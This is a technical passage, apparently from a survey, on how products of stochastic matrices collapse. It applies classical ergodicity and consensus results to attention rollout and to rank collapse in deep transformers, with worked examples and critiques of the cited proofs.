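There are infinitely many finite products, but only finitely many need checking. Anthonisse and Tijms (1975), in *On the Stability of Products of Stochastic Matrices*, show that the condition is equivalent to the existence of a length ν at which every product is scrambling. By a theorem of Paz, ν never has to exceed

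½(3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1)

This is the number of ways to pick two disjoint, non-empty sets from n tokens. To see why it appears, suppose that rows i and j of a long product do not overlap. Then, after each step, the set of tokens reachable from i is disjoint from the set reachable from j. If the product has at least as many factors as there are such pairs of sets, some pair occurs twice. Repeating the factors between the two occurrences keeps the sets disjoint forever, so the product of those factors is not ergodic.

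The bound is 6 for three tokens, 28,501 for ten, and about 10^244 for 512. Anthonisse and Tijms concede that the check may be impossible in practice for large n.

They also give a condition on single matrices. Suppose that some token s gives weight to itself in every matrix and belongs to the closed group in which every walk ends. Suppose also that the set is closed under exchanging rows, meaning that replacing row i of one matrix with row i of another gives a matrix in the set. Then column s has no zeros in any product of n − 1 or more factors. B and S do not meet this condition because walks end at token 1 under B and at token 3 under S.

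Their main result is the rate of convergence. A finite set of matrices has finitely many products of length ν, so under Wolfowitz's condition the smallest overlap γ between any two rows of any such product is positive. Each block of ν layers multiplies the spread of every column by at most 1 − γ. After L layers, every entry is therefore within (1 − γ)^⌊L/ν⌋ of its limit, where ⌊L/ν⌋ is the number of complete blocks. This bound holds with the same γ and ν for every sequence from the set. The 1975 text appears to be a first version of *Exponential convergence of products of stochastic matrices* (1977), which later authors usually cite for this result.

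### Multiplying on the left or on the right

Chatterjee and Seneta, in *Towards consensus* (1977), studied a group of people who repeatedly revise their estimates of an unknown quantity after hearing one another's estimates. Each round averages the previous round's estimates, so each new matrix multiplies on the left, as in a transformer. Left multiplication keeps the entries of each column within their earlier range, so weak ergodicity implies strong ergodicity, in which the entries also have limits.

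Weak ergodicity does not imply strong ergodicity when each new matrix multiplies on the right. Suppose both rows are (0.9, 0.1) in every odd-numbered matrix and (0.1, 0.9) in every even-numbered one. If each new matrix multiplies on the left, the product always equals the first matrix. If it multiplies on the right, the product always equals the newest matrix. The sequence is then weakly ergodic, because the product's two rows are identical at every step, but not strongly ergodic, because they alternate forever between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

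Federgruen (1977), in *On non-stationary Markov Chains with converging transition matrices*, shows how much the limit of a left product can depend on its first factor, even when the matrices in the sequence converge to an ergodic matrix A. The left products converge geometrically, however slowly the matrices approach A. But the common row v of their limit generally differs from the stationary distribution of A, which is the common row that the powers of A approach. If all entries of the first matrix are positive, so are all entries of v, even where the stationary distribution has zeros. v approaches the stationary distribution only as the product starts later in the sequence, and it does so at the rate at which the matrices approach A. Even if the last layers of a deep transformer attended in nearly the same way, the early layers would still help determine which input tokens hold the weight.

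These results need A to have a single closed group. Federgruen's *The rate of convergence for backwards products of a convergent sequence* gives examples where they fail because A has several closed groups and the matrices approach it more slowly than geometrically. The matrices in the two-token sequence with a_l = 1/(l+1)² also approach their limit this slowly, and that limit is the identity, in which each token is its own closed group.

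### Consensus among agents

Engineers later studied the same left products for networks of sensors and groups of vehicles that must agree on a number or a direction. Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues (2005), in *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking*, let each agent hold a value and replace it at every step by a weighted average of its own value and those it receives. By an earlier theorem of their co-author John Tsitsiklis and others, all agents approach a common value under three assumptions:

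- Each agent gives its own value a weight of at least α, and every other weight is either zero or at least α, with the same α > 0 at all times.
- From any time onwards, every agent eventually influences every other, directly or through intermediaries.
- If one agent sends its value to another infinitely often, it does so at least once in every B steps, for some fixed B.

The proof traces chains of influence to show that, within a fixed number of steps, each agent's value reaches every other agent with a weight no smaller than some power of α. The gap between the largest and smallest values therefore shrinks by a constant factor over each such period. The result is broader than Wolfowitz's because none of the individual matrices has to be ergodic, but narrower because it requires positive weights on the diagonal.

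Blondel and colleagues give an example showing that agreement can fail without the third assumption. Three agents start with values (0, 0, 1). Agent 1 repeatedly averages its value with agent 3's until the values are close to (1, 0, 1). Then agent 3 does the same with agent 2's until they are close to (1, 0, 0). One agent again holds a value near 1 and two hold values near 0, so the procedure can repeat with the roles exchanged. If each round of averaging is long enough, the errors add up to less than ½ and the agents never agree. All the weights are ½, 1 or 0, and everyone keeps influencing everyone else, but the intervals between some communications grow without limit. When all communication is mutual, the third assumption is unnecessary.

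Liu, Morse and colleagues, in *Contractions for Consensus Processes*, give an exact criterion for collapse when matrices have positive diagonals. A matrix is rooted if it has some token whose content can reach all the others through a chain of positive weights. For a compact set of matrices with positive diagonals, every infinite left product collapses exponentially if and only if every matrix in the set is rooted. Compact here means that the set contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, which prevents the weights that make its matrices rooted from fading to zero along a sequence.

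This criterion applies to B and S once we average each with the identity, as rollout does. The matrix ½(I + B) has rows (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½), and its root is token 1. Its mirror image, ½(I + S), has token 3 as its root. Both still have κ = 1, because their first and third rows don't overlap. But every product of two factors from this pair, including the square of either matrix, has κ = ¾. After L layers, κ is therefore at most (¾)^⌊L/2⌋, so the positive diagonal guarantees collapse for a pair that could otherwise preserve two tokens forever.

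All these proofs track the spread, the difference between the largest and smallest values. A sum of squares, such as the squared Frobenius norm of the token deviation, is less reliable because averaging can increase it. Suppose four tokens have the values (1, 0, 0, 0) in one coordinate, and the second token copies the first while the others keep their own values. The values become (1, 1, 0, 0). The spread is still 1, but the sum of squared deviations from the mean rises from 0.75 to 1. *On the Nonexistence of Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Consensus Algorithms* (Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves by example that, for a certain class of consensus algorithms, no quadratic measure works for every allowed sequence.

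### The joint spectral radius

Blondel and colleagues also describe the exact worst-case rate for a set of matrices, which generalises the second eigenvalue of a single one. The joint spectral radius of a set M is

ρ(M) = lim sup over k → ∞ of [ sup ‖M_1 M_2 … M_k‖ ]^(1/k)

where the supremum runs over all choices of k matrices from M, repetitions included. Every norm gives the same value. For row-stochastic matrices, ρ(M) is always 1, since every product leaves the all-ones vector **1** unchanged. To measure how fast differences shrink, we have to remove that direction first.

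Let U be an (n − 1) × n matrix whose rows are orthonormal and orthogonal to **1**. Multiplying by U removes what all tokens have in common and keeps their differences. For each row-stochastic A, exactly one smaller matrix A′ satisfies UA = A′U, namely A′ = UAUᵀ. Its eigenvalues are those of A with one eigenvalue 1 removed. The smaller matrix for a product is the product of the smaller matrices, because UA^(2)A^(1) = A^(2)′A^(1)′U.

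Let ρ′ be the joint spectral radius of the smaller matrices. For any q > ρ′, the differences between tokens after L layers are at most a constant times q^L, whatever sequence we draw from the set. With two tokens, A′ is the single number a_11 − a_21, whose absolute value is κ(A), so ρ′ is the largest κ in the set (or its least upper bound, if the set is infinite). With more tokens, the largest κ is only an upper bound on ρ′. Longer products give better bounds. If every product of k factors has κ at most c, then ρ′ ≤ c^(1/k).

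For the averaged pair ½(I + B) and ½(I + S), products of two factors give ρ′ ≤ √0.75, or about 0.87. Repeating one product forever can't shrink differences more slowly than the worst case does, so any such product gives a lower bound. The product of the two matrices has a second eigenvalue of about 0.65, so ρ′ ≥ √0.65, or about 0.81. The original B and S have ρ′ = 1, since repeating BS preserves a difference indefinitely.

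A value of 1 means that no single exponential rate holds for all sequences, but a particular sequence may still collapse. Blondel and colleagues note that if some matrices in the set are not ergodic, convergence may be slower than geometric and generally depends on the sequence.

### Softmax attention

With finite scores and no mask, the softmax gives every token a positive weight, so any two rows overlap in every column. Every layer is therefore scrambling, every finite product is ergodic, and BS-type traps can't occur. Wolfowitz's theorem still does not apply directly, because it assumes a finite set of matrices, and an infinite stack of layers can produce a new attention matrix at every layer.

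Stenflo's version has no limit on the number of matrices. It requires the column minima of each matrix to add up to at least c, where c > 0 is the same for every matrix. Half the L1 distance between any row of the product and its limit is then at most (1 − c)^L. If the scores in each row differ by at most w in every layer, c = e^(−w) satisfies the condition.

Such a w exists if the token vectors and the matrices W_QW_Kᵀ stay bounded over all layers, since the scores are x_iW_QW_Kᵀx_jᵀ/√d_k. The softmax alone doesn't guarantee this boundedness, so it must be assumed of the network. The divergent-sum condition allows a somewhat weaker assumption. If w_l is the largest score difference within a row of layer l, then 1 − κ(A^(l)) ≥ e^(−w_l), so the product collapses whenever the sum of e^(−w_l) diverges. Score differences can therefore grow as fast as ln l without preventing collapse.

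If they grow twice as fast, collapse can fail. Suppose there are two tokens and, in layer l, each token's score for itself exceeds its score for the other by 2 ln(l+1). The coefficient of the layer is then

κ(A^(l)) = ((l+1)² − 1)/((l+1)² + 1)

Every weight is positive at every layer, but the product of these coefficients approaches π/sinh π, or about 0.27, so more than a quarter of the original difference remains. At layer 100, this requires a score gap of only about 9.2, which makes each token's weight on itself roughly 10,000 times its weight on the other.

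These theorems also treat the sequence of matrices as given, while in a transformer each attention matrix depends on how the earlier ones changed the tokens. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) compares products of randomly generated stochastic matrices with products of attention matrices from a trained transformer, and finds that the random products lose rank more slowly. The paper attributes the difference to feedback between layers, in which attention matrices move closer to rank one as their inputs do. In pure attention, as tokens become more alike, so do their queries, and similar queries produce similar rows in the next attention matrix. This lowers the matrix's κ, which brings the tokens closer still.

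## Attention rollout and why it flattens, 2020

In the first layer of a transformer, row i of the attention matrix distributes token i's attention over the words of the input. In the fifth layer, row i distributes attention over vectors that four rounds of averaging have already mixed, so a large weight on position 3 no longer means that the third word mattered. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace the weights of deep layers back to the input.

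Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb of a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model had six layers of eight heads and no mask. An extra token, CLS, collected information from the sentence, and the classifier used only that token's final vector. The model was right 96% of the time, but in the examples they plotted, CLS spread its attention almost evenly above the third layer, so those weights don't show which word decided the answer.

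### The algorithm

Rollout uses only the attention weights from one forward pass:

1. For each layer l, average the attention matrices of all heads to get A^(l).
2. Add the identity matrix and halve the result, which gives ½(I + A^(l)).
3. Start with R_1 = ½(I + A^(1)). For each further layer, multiply on the left: R_l = ½(I + A^(l)) R_(l−1).
4. Read row i of R_L as the shares of the input tokens in output i. For a classifier, this is the CLS row.

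The identity represents the skip connection. If V holds the token vectors that enter a layer, attention with a skip connection turns them into V + AV = (I + A)V. Each row of I + A sums to 2, so halving the matrix makes it row-stochastic. This derivation leaves out the value and output projections. It weights the two branches equally because both have coefficient 1 in the formula, regardless of the sizes of the vectors they carry.

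Without the ½, the differences between tokens need not shrink in absolute size, as in the earlier case of a rank-one attention matrix. Rollout shrinks them relative to the part common to all tokens, which I + A doubles.

To inspect a single head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply its attention matrix by the head-averaged rollout of the layers below, because those layers have already mixed their heads' outputs. Their alternative to rollout, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between an output token and each input token.

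### How well rollout matched word importance

Abnar and Zuidema tested the scores against two independent measures of how much each word mattered. The first, blank-out, replaces the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The second is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. They compared these with the attention scores of CLS by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives averages over 2,000 sentences.

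| Scores | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, rollout matches blank-out much better than raw attention does. But it is only slightly better than the best raw attention, which comes from the first layer (0.71 against 0.69).

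The low value for rollout at layer 1 is odd, because there it differs from raw attention only because the identity raises the weight of CLS on itself to at least ½. The other tokens keep their order, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. Its extra weight fades in later layers, and this alone may explain some of rollout's improvement with depth.

On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, raw attention at the last layer had a correlation of only 0.09 with gradients, compared with 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also tested how BERT fills in a missing pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", both rollout and flow agreed with the model's choice, but in "Mary convinced John of [mask] love" only flow did. They caution that all these scores rest on many simplifying assumptions.

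Researchers still use the method with the same ½. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to the twelve layers of a vision transformer and notes that the scores, which estimate how much each image patch contributes to CLS, are not specific to any class.

### Paths with few and many attention steps

Multiplying out the rollout of two layers gives

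R_2 = ¼(I + A^(1) + A^(2) + A^(2)A^(1))

A quarter of the weight skips attention altogether, half of it passes through one attention matrix, and a quarter passes through both. For L layers,

R_L = 2^(−L) Σ_S A_S

where S runs over all subsets of the layers, and A_S is the product of the attention matrices in S, with the last layer leftmost. The empty subset gives the identity. There are "L choose k" subsets with k layers, so the share of the weight that takes exactly k attention steps is

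(L choose k) / 2^L

This is the binomial distribution of the number of heads in L tosses of a fair coin, with mean L/2 and standard deviation √L/2. In the random walk from output to input, the walker tosses a coin at every layer. It jumps according to the attention weights if the coin lands heads and stays where it is otherwise.

For 12 layers, 85% of the weight is on terms with four to eight attention matrices, and only 1/4096 is on the term with none. For 24 layers, 98% is on terms with 7 to 17. The rollout of a deep model is thus a mixture of products of attention matrices, with nearly all the weight on long products. If long products of these matrices have nearly identical rows, so does the rollout.

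The picture of a network as a collection of paths comes from image models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) applied it to networks with skip connections in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In a network with 54 modules, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 modules. Deleting a module removes half of all paths, yet deleting almost any single module had no noticeable effect on accuracy. Deleting a layer from VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. The output of rollout is a sum of separate contributions, one per path, because each layer is a matrix, but this isn't literally true of residual networks because their modules are nonlinear.

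The binomial shares reflect only the number of paths. Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient each path carries during training, and found that it falls roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, although a typical path is about 55 layers deep. Rollout includes no such measurement. It gives every path the same weight because it uses an attention weight of ½. With a different attention weight α, the mean number of steps would be αL.

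In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that the full rollout product looked much the same for different texts in the language models they examined, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text. They therefore split rollout by the number of steps. The terms with few steps still differed between texts.

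They tested this by training an image classifier to recognise which text an attention map came from. The classifier was trained on maps from some language models and tested on maps from another, so it could succeed only if the maps differed between texts but were similar across models for the same text. For Qwen2-1.5B, it recognised 27.9% of the texts from full rollouts, 52.6% from the one-step terms and 76.5% from the three-step terms. For Electra-base, a model without a causal mask, the figures were 13.6%, 95.2% and 58.1%. The best number of steps differed between the two models, but in both cases adding up all the paths lost information that the short paths contain.

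### How much the identity slows collapse

The Dobrushin coefficient κ, half the largest L1 distance between two rows, gives a more exact account. Let a_i be row i of A and e_i row i of the identity. Row i of ½(I + A) is then ½(e_i + a_i). By the triangle inequality, half the L1 distance between rows i and j satisfies

½‖½(e_i − e_j) + ½(a_i − a_j)‖₁ ≤ ¼‖e_i − e_j‖₁ + ¼‖a_i − a_j‖₁ ≤ ½ + ½κ(A)

since two rows of the identity are at distance 2 and two rows of A at distance 2κ(A) or less. Taking the largest value over all pairs gives

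κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A))

Biccari and colleagues prove the inequality this way. Rola derives it for any attention weight α, with (1 − α) + ακ(A) as the right-hand side. That derivation uses the rule that the coefficient of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the coefficients.

There is also a limit in the other direction. Biccari and colleagues show that for n tokens

κ(½(I + A)) ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1))

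whatever the attention matrix. They average the overlap of two rows of ½(I + A) over all pairs of tokens and find that it is at most ½ + 1/(2(n − 1)), so at least one pair overlaps by no more than that. For 256 tokens the lower limit is 0.498. With many tokens, then, one rollout factor can do little more than halve the largest difference, even if all tokens attend identically.

Over L layers, the upper bounds multiply:

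κ(R_L) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A^(1))) · … · ½(1 + κ(A^(L)))

Expanding the rollout into paths gives the same result. If every κ(A^(l)) is at most c, a product of k attention matrices has coefficient at most c^k, and averaging c^k over the binomial distribution of k gives ((1 + c)/2)^L.

If c is below 1 and the same for every layer, the bound goes to zero exponentially. If there is no such c, the product still collapses under the earlier condition that the sum of 1 − κ over all layers diverges. For a rollout factor, 1 − κ is at least ½(1 − κ(A)), so the identity at worst halves each term. If the sum diverges for the attention matrices, it therefore diverges for rollout too, and rollout still collapses, though the half-identity can delay it.

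In the 3 × 3 example, A has κ = 0.5, and ½(I + A) has the rows

(0.80, 0.15, 0.05)
(0.10, 0.80, 0.10)
(0.05, 0.15, 0.80)

Rows 1 and 3 differ by (0.75, 0, −0.75), so κ is 0.75, which equals the upper bound. If every layer has this matrix, the coefficient after L layers is exactly 0.75^L, because each layer shrinks the vector (1, 0, −1) by a factor of 0.75. After 12 layers, κ is 0.75^12 ≈ 0.032, compared with 0.5^12 ≈ 0.00024 without the identity. κ falls below 1% after 17 layers with the identity and after 7 without it.

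The identity increases the number of layers needed by a factor of about 2.4. The factor is more than 2, even though the average path takes half as many attention steps, because short paths preserve more of the difference. A path with k steps multiplies the vector (1, 0, −1) by 0.5^k. After 12 layers, the average number of steps is 6, or 4 if the paths are weighted by what they preserve.

### Two senses of "flat"

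After 12 layers, the rollout of the example has the rows

(0.303, 0.426, 0.271)
(0.284, 0.432, 0.284)
(0.271, 0.426, 0.303)

In every layer, each token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself. Yet from layer 6 onward, all three outputs in the rollout give the most weight to token 2. Flattening gives every output token the same input scores, the common row v, and hence the same ranking of inputs. The scores then no longer indicate which input mattered to which output.

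Token 2 still has 1.5 times the weight of each of the other tokens in the common row, so that row is not uniform. "Flat" can mean either that the rows of the rollout agree or that v is uniform, and a small κ implies only that the rows agree.

Biccari and colleagues show that the L1 distance between any row and the average row v is at most 2κ(R_L)(n − 1)/n. So if the weights of two inputs in v differ by more than 2κ(R_L), the two inputs have the same order in every row. In the example, 2κ(R_L) is 0.063 and token 2's weight in v exceeds the next largest by 0.14, so token 2 has the largest weight in every row. Tokens 1 and 3 have equal weight in v, and their order differs between the first and last rows at any depth, by a margin that shrinks as depth increases.

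Rollout is flat in both senses if attention is uniform. Let U = **11**ᵀ/n, the matrix in which every entry is 1/n. Since U² = U, every path with at least one attention step contributes U, and only the path with no steps contributes I. Hence

R_L = 2^(−L) I + (1 − 2^(−L)) **11**ᵀ/n

The rows differ only by the remaining share of the identity, so κ(R_L) = 2^(−L), and v is uniform at every depth.

Suppose instead that all tokens attend identically within a layer but the pattern varies from layer to layer, so that A^(l) = **1**v_lᵀ. A product of such matrices equals its rightmost factor, the one from the earliest layer on the path. Half of all paths include layer 1, a quarter skip it and include layer 2, and so on:

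R_L = 2^(−L) I + **1**(½v_1 + ¼v_2 + … + 2^(−L)v_L)ᵀ

Half the weight thus follows the first layer's pattern, however deep the network is. Real attention matrices rarely have identical rows, but the calculation suggests why noise in the early layers can matter so much. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention to judge which image patches are relevant to a task. It computes rollout over a selected range of layers and excludes the early ones as too noisy.

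A similar calculation helps explain how the rollout in Abnar and Zuidema's experiment could develop clearer patterns in the higher layers, where raw attention was nearly uniform. If layers 4 to 6 were exactly uniform, the rollout would be

R_6 = (⅛I + ⅞U) R_3

Each row of R_6 would then be one eighth of the corresponding row of R_3 plus seven eighths of the average row. The uniform layers would reduce κ by a factor of eight without changing v, so any preference for certain words that had arisen by layer 3 would remain.

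Their correlations used only the CLS row, so they could not have shown that the rows were becoming alike. Flattening doesn't matter much for a classifier that uses only CLS, because the scores remain useful if v reflects which words were important. But it is a problem for questions about several outputs, such as which words each of two pronouns refers to, because both pronouns would get the same answer.

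The common row can be very uneven. A causal mask pushes the row's weight towards the first tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. In image models, *ASAP* (2026) uses the concentration to decide which tokens the model can discard. It treats the tokens that attract disproportionate attention as the place where the Markov chain's mass gathers, and measures the relevance of the other tokens by their distance from that place.

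Shallow models avoid this flattening. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (Bao, Lai and Gilpin, 2026) computed rollout for two-layer models that forecast time series from physical systems, and measured its stable rank, a smooth version of rank that is 1 for a matrix of rank one. The stable rank rose roughly linearly with the dimension of the motion that produced the series. With two layers, a quarter of the rollout is still the identity and only a quarter is the product of both attention matrices, so the rollout can still depend on the data in ways that a matrix with identical rows could not.

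## Rank collapse in pure attention, 2021

In pure attention, similar tokens produce similar attention rows, which make the tokens even more similar in the next layer. The classical theorems leave out this feedback between layers. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that, once the tokens are close enough together, the feedback makes them collapse much faster than the classical theory predicts.

### One path for each choice of heads

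Written out with its additive constants, the output of L layers with H heads each is

X^L = Σ (A^(L)_h_L … A^(1)_h_1) X (W^(1)_h_1 … W^(L)_h_L) + **1**bᵀ

where the sum runs over all H^L ways of choosing one head h_l in each layer l. Dong and colleagues call each choice a path. The additive constants of all layers end up in the single term **1**bᵀ, because averaging leaves identical rows identical. They shift every token by the same amount, so they don't affect the token deviation.

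Each term has the form of a single-head network. Adding layers multiplies the number of paths, but Dong and colleagues argue that the extra paths can't compensate for how fast each path loses the differences between tokens.

The paths depend on one another, because a head in layer 5 computes its attention matrix from the vectors that enter that layer, and these are sums over all paths through the first four layers. A theorem about single-head networks therefore doesn't apply to an individual path. The proof for H heads instead bounds the sum of all heads, one layer at a time.

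### The bound

For a matrix M, let ‖M‖₁ be the largest column sum of absolute values and ‖M‖_∞ the largest row sum. Dong and colleagues measure size by combining the two:

‖M‖_{1,∞} = √(‖M‖₁ ‖M‖_∞)

This is not quite a norm, since it can violate the triangle inequality. Write W_QK for W_QW_Kᵀ, the matrix through which the tokens enter the scores, and let β be a number such that ‖W_QK‖₁ ‖W_V‖_{1,∞} ≤ β in every layer. As before, d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. For a single-head network of L layers, the theorem states that

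‖res(X^L)‖_{1,∞} ≤ (4β/√d_k)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖_{1,∞}^(3^L)

The formula comes from applying the bound for one layer L times. With c = 4β/√d_k, one layer turns a deviation of size y into one of size at most cy³. After two layers the deviation is at most c(cy³)³ = c⁴y⁹, and after L layers the exponent of c is 1 + 3 + … + 3^(L−1) = (3^L − 1)/2. With H heads per layer, c is H times as large.

The table compares this bound for c = 0.5 with a classical bound in which every layer halves the deviation. Both start from a deviation of 1.

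| Layers | Fixed factor 0.5 | Cubic bound, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.00012 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0000000000009 |

Shrinking the residual by a fixed factor per layer adds the same number of correct decimal places at every layer, while the cubic bound roughly triples the number of correct places per layer. Dong and colleagues estimate that reducing the residual by three orders of magnitude takes about a dozen layers with a fixed factor and two or three at the cubic rate.

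### Where the third power comes from

Write the tokens as X = **1**xᵀ + R, where x is their common part and R = res(X) is the deviation. The matrix of scores is then

(**1**xᵀ + R) W_QK (**1**xᵀ + R)ᵀ / √d_k

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them, those ending in x**1**ᵀ, are constant along each row. The softmax ignores such terms, because adding the same number to all scores in a row multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The other two terms are

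**1**rᵀ + E, where r = RW_QKᵀx/√d_k and E = RW_QKRᵀ/√d_k

Without E, every token would have the same scores r, so every row of the attention matrix would be q = softmax(r). E contains the deviation R twice, so halving R reduces E to a quarter.

The next step turns a bound on E into one on the weights. Let w_i be the largest entry minus the smallest in row i of E. Then A_ij lies between e^(−w_i)q_j and e^(w_i)q_j. As long as w_i is at most 1.256, e^(w_i) ≤ 1 + 2w_i, and so

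|A_ij − q_j| ≤ 2w_i q_j

Since A**1** = **1**, the average that attention computes is

AX = **1**(xᵀ + qᵀR) + (A − **1**qᵀ)R

The first part is the same for all tokens. All remaining differences are in (A − **1**qᵀ)R, whose first factor is of the order of R² and whose second is R. Their product is of the order of R³. Multiplying by W_V and keeping track of the norms gives the constant c. (The paper applies its inequality for A directly to AR, which is not valid where R has negative entries. Bounding absolute values, as here, avoids the problem.)

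The original proof also replaces a sum over tokens by its largest term. Dong and colleagues correct this in a revised version by inserting a factor γ, so that c = 4γβ/√d_k. This factor depends on how the score differences are distributed over the rows. From its definition, it can be as small as 1/√n and never needs to exceed √(n/2), which is 8 for n = 128 tokens. The revised version also states a condition omitted from the original, that no w_i exceeds 1.256.

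The vector r contains R once, so it also goes to zero as the tokens converge, if x stays bounded. The later attention matrices in a deep stack therefore become nearly uniform. But the common row v of the product of all the matrices need not be uniform, because the early layers largely determine it.

### How local the theorem is

If y is the size of the deviation, the bound for one layer cubes √c·y. Cubing shrinks a positive number only if it is below 1, so the theorem guarantees collapse only if the initial deviation is below c^(−1/2), which is about 1.41 for c = 0.5. From an initial deviation of 1.5, the bound grows to 1.69, 2.40, 6.9 and 167 over four layers, so it doesn't show whether the tokens collapse.

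A limit of 1.41 is very strict in this norm. If every entry of R has magnitude a, then ‖R‖_{1,∞} = a√(nd), which is about 314a for 128 tokens of width 768. To meet the limit, a would have to be below 0.0045, whereas layer normalisation typically gives token vectors entries of size around 1. The theorem therefore applies only to tokens that are already almost equal. Dong and colleagues call their condition rather pessimistic, because collapse was widespread in their experiments.

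The Birkhoff coefficient gives a version without this restriction. For a single head, the quantity Δ introduced with that coefficient can be rewritten as

Δ = max over i, j, k, l of (x_i − x_j) W_QK (x_k − x_l)ᵀ / √d_k

where x_i is token i's vector, written as a row. Let D be the largest distance between any two tokens and ‖W‖ the most by which a matrix W can stretch a vector. Averaging shrinks D by at least the factor κ(A), which is at most tanh(Δ/4). After one layer, the largest distance D′ therefore satisfies

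D′ ≤ ‖W_V‖ · D · tanh(‖W_QK‖ D²/(4√d_k))

When D is small, tanh is close to its argument and the bound is cubic, as in the theorem. When D is large, tanh is close to 1 and the guaranteed reduction almost disappears.

Two tokens on a line attain this bound exactly. If they are at D/2 and −D/2, and W_QK, W_V and d_k are all 1, one layer changes the distance between them from D to D′ = D·tanh(D²/4). From D = 2, the distance falls to 1.52, 0.80, 0.13 and then 0.0005. From D = 4, 99.97% of each token's attention is on itself, and the distance takes about 110 layers to reach 2. These tokens collapse from any starting distance, but the theorem, with c = 4, guarantees collapse only for D below 0.71. Here, most of the layers are needed to bring the tokens close enough for the cubic rate to apply.

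Larger value matrices can prevent the collapse. With W_V = 1.5, the distance between the same two tokens grows from D = 2 to 2.28, 2.96 and 4.33. The growing distance widens the gaps between scores, so each token's attention increasingly concentrates on itself. Relative to a common part that also grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, the difference never falls below 64% of its original size. So the claim in the paper's title, that pure attention loses rank doubly exponentially, is not true for every choice of weights and inputs.

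### Removing the skip connections from trained models

Dong and colleagues looked for collapse in the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran each model, both intact and with components removed, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. After every layer, they divided the size of the token deviation by the size of the whole representation. Without skip connections, this relative deviation fell rapidly towards zero in all three models, both before and after training.

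For the trained models, the experiment shows that skip connections prevent collapse with those particular weights. It doesn't show that a network trained without skip connections would collapse, because training adapted each layer to inputs that included the skip path. Dong and colleagues raise the same problem for the MLPs. Adding MLPs back did not seem to slow the collapse, but without skip connections the MLPs receive drastically different inputs from those in training, and Dong and colleagues expect retraining to help.

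The same mismatch affects attention, because removing the skip connections changes the attention matrices that the layers compute. The experiment therefore can't show whether the product of the intact model's matrices has collapsed. The untrained networks avoid the mismatch, since their weights are not adapted to any input, but their collapse is evidence only about random weights.

A rapid fall does not by itself establish the cubic rate, since a fall by a fixed factor per layer can also be rapid. The two can be told apart on a logarithmic scale, where a fixed factor per layer gives a straight line and a cubic rate gives a curve that steepens with each layer.

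A second experiment avoided the mismatch by training a network without skip connections from the start. Dong and colleagues trained a single transformer layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle of radius 0.3. Each arc had 1,000 positions. During training, the layer received the correct current positions and learned to predict the next ones with almost no error. At test time, it received its own predictions instead, which is equivalent to running a deep network with the same weights in every layer.

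Without skip connections or MLPs, the two points left their arcs and converged to a single point. Convergence slowed as the hidden dimension rose from 32 to 128, where it was hardly visible. Dong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a larger β. This is consistent with the theorem, but β appears only in an upper bound, so a larger β allows slower convergence but doesn't guarantee it.

The result doesn't necessarily reflect a cubic rate over most of the distance. To keep the points on opposite sides of the circle, the value matrix must exactly offset the averaging by attention. In the two-token example with W_V = 1.5, the two effects balance at D ≈ 1.79, but this balance is unstable. Tokens slightly closer together collapse, and tokens slightly further apart separate. If something similar happens on the circle, a tiny error can decide the outcome. A layer that shortens the distance by 0.1%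 per step leaves 37% of it after 1,000 steps.

### Collapse as the number of tokens grows

Low rank can also arise within a single layer. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) studied one untrained attention layer as the number of tokens n grows. They assumed that the token vectors are orthonormal, which requires n ≤ d, and that the query and key matrices have random Gaussian entries.

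The analysis uses the singular values of A, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. The largest tends to 1, while the second is close to 2σ/√n, where σ depends on the variance of the random weights. Every entry of A is 1/n on average. The deviations from this average behave like random noise and stretch any vector by a factor that shrinks as 1/√n, so for large n, A is close to the uniform matrix, which has rank one.

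Nait Saada and colleagues call this rank collapse in width. They measure it by the stable rank of the layer output's covariance matrix XXᵀ, which holds the dot products between all pairs of tokens. The stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, tends to 1 as n grows.

The paper gives the difference from 1 as O(n^(−3)) after one layer and O(n^(1−4ℓ)) after ℓ layers. A direct estimate gives a slower rate. With value weights of variance one, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance is about d, while the other n − 1 eigenvalues add up to a constant times d. The sum of their squares is then at least of order d²/n, so the difference from 1 can't shrink faster than 1/n.

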